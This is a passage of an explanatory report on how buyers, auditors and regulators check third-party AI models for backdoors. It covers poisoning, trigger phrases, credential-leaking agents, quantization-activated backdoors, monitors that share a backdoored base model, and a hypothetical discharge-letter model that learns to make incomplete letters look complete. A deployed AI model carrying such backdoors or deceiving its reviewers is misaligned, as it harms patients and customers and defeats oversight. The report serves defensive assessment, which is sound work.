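As with backdoors, a clean result multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by $(1-s)/(1-f)$, but here $s$ is the audit's sensitivity to unplanted objectives, which nobody has measured. Suppose the prior probability of such an objective is 10% and the false positive rate $f$ is 5%. AuditBench has no clean models from which to estimate $f$, but its success rates can illustrate how much the probability of a hidden objective after a clean result depends on $s$.

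| Assumed sensitivity to unplanted objectives | Probability of one after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 51.3%, as for AuditBench's easiest group | 5.4% |
| 22.2%, as for its hardest group | 8.3% |
| 5%, no better than guessing | 10% |

A scan for planted trigger phrases probably belongs near the bottom of this table. If the discharge-letter model had learned to make incomplete letters look complete, Microsoft's scanner might have no memorised poisoned examples or trigger phrases to find. The hospital's audit report should therefore include the sentence "We did not test for objectives that arose in training."

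The hospital can test for this objective more directly by having clinicians compare a random sample of letters with the full patient records, without a time limit. It can then count how many of the faulty letters busy doctors had approved. Random sampling works better here than it does for backdoors, because the faults should appear on ordinary notes. The clinicians have to check the records rather than rely on the letters, since a letter written to win approval could mislead them too.

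## What standards and laws require

A vendor may offer the hospital a certificate that its classifier conforms to a law or standard, instead of test results. The certificate's value depends on what that law or standard requires. For example, a vendor can meet a requirement to assess the risk of poisoning by doing the assessment, even if its model has a backdoor.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI used in robot-assisted surgery as examples. The duties fall mainly on the provider, which is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The vendor is the provider of the X-ray classifier. If the hospital trains its own classifier, it may become the provider and take on these duties.

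Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* text requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and deal with attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning). A provider that fine-tunes someone else's base model therefore has to consider whether that model has a backdoor, although the article doesn't use the word.

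Article 15 does not define "where appropriate", and it does not specify a detector, a minimum sensitivity or a maximum attack success rate. One provider might only filter its training data, while another might also plant backdoors in test copies of its model and measure how many its scanner finds. Both could argue that their measures were appropriate.

The wording also limits which attackers are covered. An outsider who poisons scraped web pages is clearly an unauthorised third party. A provider that deliberately sells a backdoored model is not, although it would probably be breaking other laws. It is debatable whether a rogue engineer at the provider would count. This provision therefore gives little protection to a buyer that mainly fears a dishonest supplier.

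Providers must also declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 has no similar rule for the results of poisoning tests. A vendor selling Gu and colleagues' backdoored road-sign classifier could truthfully declare its high accuracy on ordinary images. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and the Act's security rules for general-purpose models.

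Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist, illustrates the evidence a provider might collect. Its yes-or-no items include whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy and error rates and has completed and recorded robustness tests. A "yes" on robustness shows that the tests took place, but not how likely they were to reveal a backdoor. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself.

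### High-risk duties that have not started

None of these high-risk duties applied in late 2026, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

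The X-ray classifier is probably a medical device, in which case the later date applies. The discharge-letter model and the insurer's claims summariser may not be high-risk if they only draft and summarise text.

A provision linking the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

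### The unfinished cybersecurity standard

Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to supply the technical detail missing from Article 15. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, each such standard comes with an annex matching its clauses to those requirements. An authority can still overturn the presumption with evidence.

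CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research reports that the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the first harmonised standard took effect on 14 October 2026. It covers a provider's quality management, meaning its internal procedures. The hospital would learn from a certificate under this standard how the vendor organises its work, but very little about any one model.

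The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. It went out for public comment in May 2026, and the German standards body DIN (2026) took comments until 15 July. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, but following the standard will create no presumption of conformity until the EU lists it.

The draft deals with backdoors more directly than the Act does. It defines model poisoning as deliberate manipulation of, for instance, a model's parameters, architecture, training process or pre-trained components, and it lists backdoors as one result. This definition covers most of the ways an attacker could plant a backdoor. A separate category, "model flaw", covers weaknesses that exist without any attack, which might include some trigger-like ones.

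The draft also has clauses on preventing and detecting model poisoning, testing a system's resistance to it, and acceptance criteria. It includes a heading on what the tester assumes about the attacker's knowledge under tests with adversarial inputs, but not under the poisoning tests. The poisoning tests should have one too, because attackers who plant backdoors can adapt to a detector just as those who craft adversarial inputs can.

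The stated aim of the CEN-CENELEC standard is to give "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal. But if a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The introduction also disclaims any guarantee against all possible attacks, and a vendor who advertises conformity with the standard should repeat this disclaimer.

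The first published version of a European AI standard may not reflect all the criticism it received. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards. If a draft passes the public enquiry and the bodies skip the formal vote, they leave the comments for the next version. A reviewer could therefore point out that a poisoning test is too weak and still see it published unchanged. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 for more transparency in how these standards are developed.

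### General-purpose models and their code of practice

A different part of the Act sets obligations for developers who put general-purpose models, such as large language models, on the EU market. These rules have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training content, although free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. If a model poses "systemic risk", which broadly means it is among the most capable, its developer must also evaluate it, including with adversarial testing, and keep it secure. None of these duties mentions backdoors by name. The insurance company might learn from a training summary that a base model was trained on scraped web pages, but it couldn't use the summary to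 find 250 poisoned documents among them.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its security measures include checking training data for signs of tampering, which is the closest it comes to a duty to look for poisoning. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must also divide responsibility for risk among four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must give the people in those roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. This should make it clear who has to act if someone reports a backdoor.

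Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard can do that, and European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is the most detailed European text already in force. ETSI, another European standards body, adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link the standard to any directive or regulation, so an organisation has to follow it only if a contract or some other rule requires it.

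Most of the provisions are for developers, who create or adapt models, and system operators, who deploy them. The insurance company would be both if it fine-tuned and deployed a Qwen model. The provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Four requirements are most relevant to third-party models.

| Provision | Requirement | Evidence that could satisfy it | Backdoors it could miss |
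|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.3-2 | Operators must be able to justify in writing any use of a poorly documented or poorly secured model | A memo explaining the choice | Any in the model, and any in well-documented models |
| 5.2.3-3 | Developers and operators must re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use | Test records | Any whose trigger is not in the tests |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers must release hashes of the model components they share | A list of hashes | Any planted before hashing |
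| 5.2.4-2 | Developers must record where public training data came from, how they got it and how the model uses it | Source records | Any from poisoned data that nobody has reported |

ETSI's example of a justification under 5.2.3-2 is that no other supplier had the component. The operator must also assess the risk, put mitigating controls in place and share the documentation with end-users. Requiring a justification doesn't make the model safer by itself, but it forces the operator to give a reason that others can challenge. A supplier can avoid triggering the provision by documenting the model well, but good documentation is no evidence against a backdoor that the supplier hides or doesn't know about.

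Provision 5.2.3-3 requires re-running evaluations, which could be valuable, but it doesn't specify which ones. A buyer of PoisonGPT could have met the requirement by repeating the ToxiGen benchmark, and would have noticed almost nothing. Running a scanner whose sensitivity the buyer had measured would also meet the requirement, and would provide far better evidence.

The hashes that 5.2.4-1.2 requires cover model components, not the items in the training data.

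Provision 5.2.4-2 aims to make poisoned public data traceable later, because ETSI expects that discovery is "likely to occur after training (if at all)". ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as the address of a scraped page, and the date and time of collection. The date matters because pages change. If researchers report that a domain served poisoned images from March to June, a developer whose records show it was scraped in January can probably rule out that attack, but one who recorded only the address can't. A hash of each item, which Carlini and colleagues recommend, would be better. The address and date are only recommendations, so a developer could conform with much vaguer records.

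The standard also requires operators and developers to carry out a risk assessment and due diligence when they use an external component (5.1.2-4). It recommends that they use independent security testers (5.2.5-2.1) and that operators analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, including behaviour caused by poisoning (5.4.2-2). Because independent testing is only recommended, a supplier can test its own model and still conform.

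ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2 comes close to requiring a result. Developers and operators "shall ensure" that systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks, which ETSI defines to include data poisoning. Read literally, this would require a model to withstand any poisoning, which nobody knows how to demonstrate. But ETSI also acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls (5.1.3-4). The two provisions are consistent only if "withstand" means taking sensible precautions.

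ETSI plans a companion specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformance, but Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development. Without a common method, assessors must decide for themselves what counts as re-running an evaluation, so two certificates could represent very different amounts of work. A buyer offered a certificate should ask what method the assessor used and which evaluations the supplier repeated.

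The standard builds on the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice on AI Cyber Security, which went through a public consultation in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes an earlier ETSI version with 13 principles and 72 detailed items. The new standard also has 13 principles, and Wired-Gov reported that the UK planned to update its code to match. A supplier that follows the UK code would therefore give a buyer much the same kind of evidence as one that follows EN 304 223, with the same gaps.

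### US guidance and procurement

NIST AI 100-2 E2025, a taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary guidance. It sets out terms, attacks and defences rather than requirements, so nobody can meaningfully be certified under it. It describes designing defences as ad hoc and fallible, because many machine learning tasks have no algorithm with proven security.

In May 2025, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and foreign partners published *AI Data Security*. They advise organisations that use another party's foundation model to seek assurances about its training data, including certification that the data contained no known compromised data. A developer that has never looked for poisoned pages could truthfully sign such a statement, because it covers only known compromises.

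The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it. If an agency can't get the model, source code or data, it must test another way, such as by sending queries or by giving the vendor test data and getting back the results. These methods are practical for checking ordinary performance, but queries can't find a signature-based backdoor. If the vendor runs the test, the agency must also trust the organisation it is checking.

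In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress directed the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering supply-chain risks and tampering, and to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. A ban based on origin doesn't depend on detecting backdoors, so it works even against undetectable ones. But it also excludes the banned developer's clean models and does nothing about American models trained on poisoned data.

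The US government also tests foreign models. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House asked NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to assess the risks of adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published that September, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the US models tested. Agents based on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those based on the US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

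These weaknesses are serious, and a buyer should take them into account, but testers can provoke them without knowing any secret trigger. Neither a good score nor a bad one on these tests would show whether DeepSeek's models have a backdoor.

### Certifying a process

| Text | Whom it binds | What conformity would mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider took measures against poisoning that its assessment found appropriate |
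| prEN 18282 | Nobody while it is a draft | Once the EU lists it, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements it covers |
| Code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models who sign it | The developer follows agreed procedures for managing risk |
| EN 304 223 | Organisations that adopt it or agree to it in a contract | The required assessments, tests and records exist |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | The agency tested the system before use, possibly only by queries |

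These standards and laws mainly require organisations to take sensible precautions and keep evidence that they did, and none of them certifies that a model has no backdoor.

There is a good case for laws and standards that neither demand proof that a model has no backdoor nor name a particular detector. For some models, no efficient inspection can detect a backdoor, so no honest supplier could provide that proof. A named detector would soon go out of date, and attackers would know what to evade. Duties about training can also prevent attacks that an audit of the finished file would miss.

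The main criticism of process certificates is that they can give buyers false assurance. A hospital board that sees "conforms to EN 304 223" may assume that someone looked for backdoors and would have found one. Assessors can check documents more easily than weights, so suppliers have a reason to spend their money on documents. A presumption of conformity could also lead a buyer to think further tests are unnecessary.

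A certificate should reassure a buyer only to the extent that it is harder to get for a backdoored model than for a clean one. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of clean models and 80% of backdoored models could get one, because most suppliers of backdoored models don't know about the backdoor. The certificate would then multiply the odds of a backdoor by 80/90, which would lower a prior probability of 1% only to 0.89%. If the required measures stopped half of all poisoning attempts, the probability would fall to about 0.5%, but nobody seems to have measured how many attempts they stop.

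The criticism is a reason to keep the process duties and add measured results to them. The acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 would be a natural place for these results. CEN-CENELEC could require providers to plant backdoors of a stated type in copies of their model, including some designed to evade the detector. Providers would then have to report how many backdoors the detector found and how many clean copies it flagged. EN 304 223 could require dated source records, which it now only recommends, and add a provision on who chose the random numbers used in training.

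The hospital can write the same demands into its contract with the X-ray vendor without waiting for either change. It can also require the vendor to name the evaluations it repeated, not just confirm that it conforms.

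## Deciding whether to deploy and when to audit again

No audit or certificate removes all doubt about a third-party model, so the buyer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the job the model will do. The buyer can accept the model, accept it with restricted permissions, ask the supplier for more evidence, choose a different model, or do without one. Buyers can reasonably make different choices based on the same scan result, because a backdoor in a program that sorts reviews does much less harm than one in a program that can make payments.

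### Comparing expected losses

Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model has a backdoor that somebody uses within a year, and let $L$ be the damage if that happens. Deploying the model as it is then has an expected loss of $\pi L$ over that year.

A scan costs $C$, catches a share $s$ of backdoored models and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean ones. If the buyer replaces every flagged model with a clean one at a cost $R$, the expected total becomes

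$$C + \pi(1-s)L + \bigl[\pi s + (1-\pi)f\bigr]R$$

Restrictions reduce the damage but not the probability. If they cost $K$ a year and cut the damage to $L'$, the expected total cost is $K + \pi L'$.

The table applies this to three invented companies. Each starts with a 1% probability that someone will use a backdoor within the year. Each has a scanner suited to its model. The scanner costs $3,000 to run, catches 40% of backdoors and flags 5% of clean models. For comparison, Microsoft's scanner would catch about 44% if half of all attackers evaded it.

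| | Sentiment classifier | Coding assistant | Agent with credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from a backdoor | $20,000 | $2 million | $40 million |
| Damage with restrictions | $10,000 | $400,000 | $4 million |
| Yearly cost of restrictions | $1,000 | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of replacing a flagged model | $1,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected total: no scan, no restrictions | $200 | $20,000 | $400,000 |
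| Expected total: scan only | $3,200 | $16,100 | $245,700 |
| Expected total: restrictions only | $1,100 | $9,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected total: both | $4,100 | $11,500 | $89,700 |

### A sentiment classifier

A retailer wants to use a third-party model to sort customer reviews into positive and negative for a monthly report. A backdoor could make the model count complaints containing a certain phrase as positive, and the retailer might then reorder a bad product. If the expected loss is $200, a $3,000 scan isn't worth buying, even if it is perfect. The retailer should compare the file's hash with the publisher's, which costs almost nothing, and accept the model.

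### A coding assistant on internal software

A software company wants to use a downloaded model to write code for its internal tools. The model might write code with a hidden flaw that an intruder later exploits. A backdoor scan is worth buying if the company takes no other precautions, but restricting the model helps more. The model can propose changes but not merge them, and it runs without network access. A program checks every change for security flaws, and then a person reviews it.

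Once these restrictions are in place, the scan is no longer worth its cost. It would cut the expected damage by $1,600, but running it and replacing flagged models would cost about $4,100.

The table's assumption that restrictions prevent 80% of the damage may be optimistic. Limiting the assistant's permissions doesn't limit the code it writes, which will run with whatever permissions the internal tool has. Most of the protection therefore comes from review, and in the experiment on the misleading coding model, people accepted nearly half of its wrong programs. Restrictions would still be better than the scan if they prevented only 45% of the damage.

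### An agent holding credentials

Suppose a logistics company wants an agent to pay suppliers and manage its cloud servers. If the agent's model has a backdoor, it could leak the credentials it uses for that work. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model, which then revealed a project's credentials when the trigger appeared in its input.

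A scan would reduce the logistics company's expected total by more than $150,000, to about $245,700. Restricting what the agent can do would reduce it to $100,000. The company could give the agent credentials that expire after an hour, let it pay only existing suppliers up to a daily limit, and require a person to approve anything else. ETSI requires organisations that follow its standard to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs. A scan is still worth adding in this case, because the agent could do $4 million of damage within those limits.

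A trustworthy training record from the supplier would save the company about another $12,000 if it halved the probability of a backdoor. The company should ask for the record if obtaining and checking it would cost less than that.

Replacing the model is the better choice if the company can't restrict the agent. Suppose a model from a well-known developer costs an extra $150,000 a year and has a 0.1% chance of containing a backdoor that someone uses. Its expected total cost would be $190,000, which is less than the cost of only scanning the original model but more than double the cost of restricting and scanning it. The company should reject the agent altogether if the agent is worth less than $89,700 a year.

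These calculations treat a 1% chance of losing $40 million the same as a certain loss of $400,000. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $40 million should give that outcome more weight. This favours restrictions, which limit the loss, over scans, which only make it less likely.

### When restrictions help more than another scan

If restrictions and a scan both cost little compared with the expected loss, the buyer can compare the share of damage that restrictions prevent (90% for the agent) with the share of backdoors that a scan catches (40%). A second scan would probably catch less than the first, because scanners tend to miss the same backdoors.

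Ordinary software outside the model can enforce a payment limit, so the limit works even against a backdoor that no inspection can detect. It also limits the damage from mistakes and from objectives nobody planted.

Restrictions help less when the model's answer itself can cause harm. The hospital's X-ray classifier needs no credentials, but it can harm a patient by labelling an urgent scan "routine". The hospital could have a radiologist look at every "routine" scan within a few hours, but it would then lose much of the time the classifier was supposed to save.

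The probability of a backdoor is a guess, so it is more useful to know the probability at which a decision changes than the expected total. For the coding assistant, restrictions are worth adding if the probability is above about 0.3%, and a scan is worth adding to them only above about 2.6%. The software company can therefore skip the scan without settling whether the probability is 0.5% or 2%. For the restricted agent, a scan is worth adding above about 0.35%.

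### Layers that fail together

Reese and colleagues conclude that no single safeguard is enough. They advise organisations to combine careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filters on inputs and outputs, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. They warn that nobody can yet be sure of removing a backdoor completely, so a buyer who confirms that a model has one should replace the model instead of trying to repair it.

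Extra layers of defense, like extra scanners, add little if they share a weakness. For example, a company might monitor its agent with a second model fine-tuned from the same base. If the base model has a backdoor, the trigger that makes the agent misbehave could also keep the monitor from flagging it.

The objection is a reason to choose layers that depend on different things. Microsoft's scanner relies on a model writing out its memorised trigger, so a second scanner that relies on the same behaviour would add little. Activation matching could add more. When Haselhorst and colleagues used it to score 512 texts their Harry Potter model had written freely, the one text related to the backdoor ranked second. The first and third texts were meaningless numbers, so a person would still have had to recognise the relevant text, but only among a handful.

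Before paying for another layer of defense, the buyer can write down how an attacker would defeat each existing layer and check whether the same method would defeat the new one. For example, a poisoned web page in the supplier's training data could get past a signature check and a scan for fixed phrases, but it would not get past a payment limit.

### How long an audit stays valid

An audit result applies to one set of weights in one configuration, including the chat template, system prompt and tools. Running the same scanner on the same file a year later would mostly repeat the first result, so a buyer should audit again when something has changed rather than on a fixed schedule.

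| What changed | What the buyer should do |
|---|---|
| The weights, by fine-tuning | Repeat the scan and behaviour tests |
| The weights, by merging | Treat the result as a new model and check where every parent came from |
| The supplier's version | Repeat the whole audit, including the provenance checks |
| The precision of the weights | Test the new copy and compare it with the original |
| The prompt, template or tools | Repeat the behaviour tests in the new configuration |
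| The model's permissions or purpose | Recalculate the expected loss, even if the audit result still applies |
| What is known about attacks | Rescan with better tools, or check whether newly reported poisoned data was in the training set |

A change of purpose is easy to overlook because the model file stays the same. If the retailer starts using its sentiment classifier to decide which products to withdraw as unsafe, its potential loss could rise from $20,000 to $2 million.

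Fine-tuning can change behaviour that the new training data doesn't cover. *SafeTune* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless examples made several families of open models more willing to obey harmful requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning could make a model look safer or less safe depending on the benchmark. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends repeating safety tests after fine-tuning in every language the model will serve, including languages absent from the new data. These studies measured refusals, not backdoors, but they show that a buyer can't assume old test results still hold after fine-tuning.

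Merging is even less predictable, so auditing each parent model separately is not enough. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that a merged model may behave unsafely even if none of its parents did. It also describes work in which merging spread backdoors and other work in which averaging the weights removed them. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) warns that a model may lose its resistance to jailbreaks when it is merged.

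A new version of a model may have less in common with the old one than its name suggests. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* examines NVIDIA's Nemotron family, in which some models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights, and some from NVIDIA's own.

### Quantization

Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, deserves particular attention because many people treat a quantized copy as the same model. The copy may have nearly the same accuracy, but *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) points out that two versions can both answer 75% of questions correctly without getting the same questions right.

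Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies, in which each weight takes one of sixteen values. When given the start of a compliant answer, a Qwen model produced harmful content for 18.0% of requests at its original precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. A Llama model's compliance with jailbreak prompts instead fell from 45.0% at its original precision to 34.8% at 4 bits.

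Another common 4-bit format changed neither model noticeably. Kaya also replaced the real rounding errors with shuffled or random ones of the same size, which had almost no effect on average. The result therefore depends on exactly how the converter rounds the weights, so a test of one 4-bit copy doesn't cover another.

Kaya's method would also suit a buyer. It gives both versions the same $n$ prompts and counts those on which only the original complies, $b$, and those on which only the copy does, $c$. The change in the rate is

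$$\frac{c-b}{n}$$

For the Llama model, $b$ was 54, $c$ was 13 and $n$ was 400, which is a fall of about 10 percentage points. The buyer needs many prompts because individual answers can change for trivial reasons. In one test, even converting models to 8-bit changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, although the overall rates stayed about the same.

A change this large could invalidate the hospital's claim that no mark can make its X-ray classifier label more than 10% of urgent scans as routine. If a mark succeeded on 8% of urgent scans at full precision, the hospital couldn't assume that the rate would stay below 10% in a quantized copy.

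Quantization can also interfere with detectors. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five backdoor defences on image classifiers. Only one, Neural Cleanse, worked at full precision. None detected the backdoors at 8 bits, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier but missed the one in a classifier of everyday objects. The study covered just one kind of attack. Other researchers have shown that an attacker can build a backdoor that stays dormant until someone quantizes the model.

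The buyer must therefore audit the form of the model it will deploy. It makes sense to scan the full-precision original too, since some detectors work better on it, but a clean result there can't replace an audit of the converted copy. The coding company, for instance, should convert the verified weights itself, scan both files, and run its behaviour tests on the copy its developers will use.

### Contract terms that shift the risk

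A company that downloads free weights usually bears any loss alone. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that companies running open models themselves may get no indemnity, a promise by the provider to cover certain losses. A hosting provider may offer indemnity for the same model. But a customer who can only query a hosted model can't scan its weights, so it should negotiate access for an auditor as well as indemnity.

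The hospital is buying its X-ray classifier from a vendor, so it can ask for these terms:

- Data and upstream models. The vendor lists the sources of its training and fine-tuning data, with collection dates, and names every model it started from.
- Access for auditors. An auditor chosen by the hospital may inspect the weights and, under a confidentiality agreement, the training data and code. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that tests of inputs and outputs alone can't show what a modified model might do, and that full access allows more rigorous estimates of the worst case.
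- Notice of updates. The vendor gives 60 days' notice of any change to the weights, precision or configuration, and keeps the old version available until the hospital has audited the new one. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again, but the contract can make this compulsory.
- Liability. The vendor pays for investigation, replacement and resulting claims if the model has a backdoor or if any of its statements about the model are false.

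The second half of the liability term may be more useful than the first. The hospital might never prove that a harmful error came from a backdoor, let alone who planted it. It could much more easily prove that the vendor had left out a data source or changed the weights without notice.

An indemnity is also worth no more than the supplier can pay. If the logistics company's supplier accepted liability up to $1 million, the company's expected loss would fall by at most $10,000, compared with $360,000 from restricting the agent. The company should still ask for the indemnity, since a supplier that is liable for damage from a backdoor has more reason to look for one.
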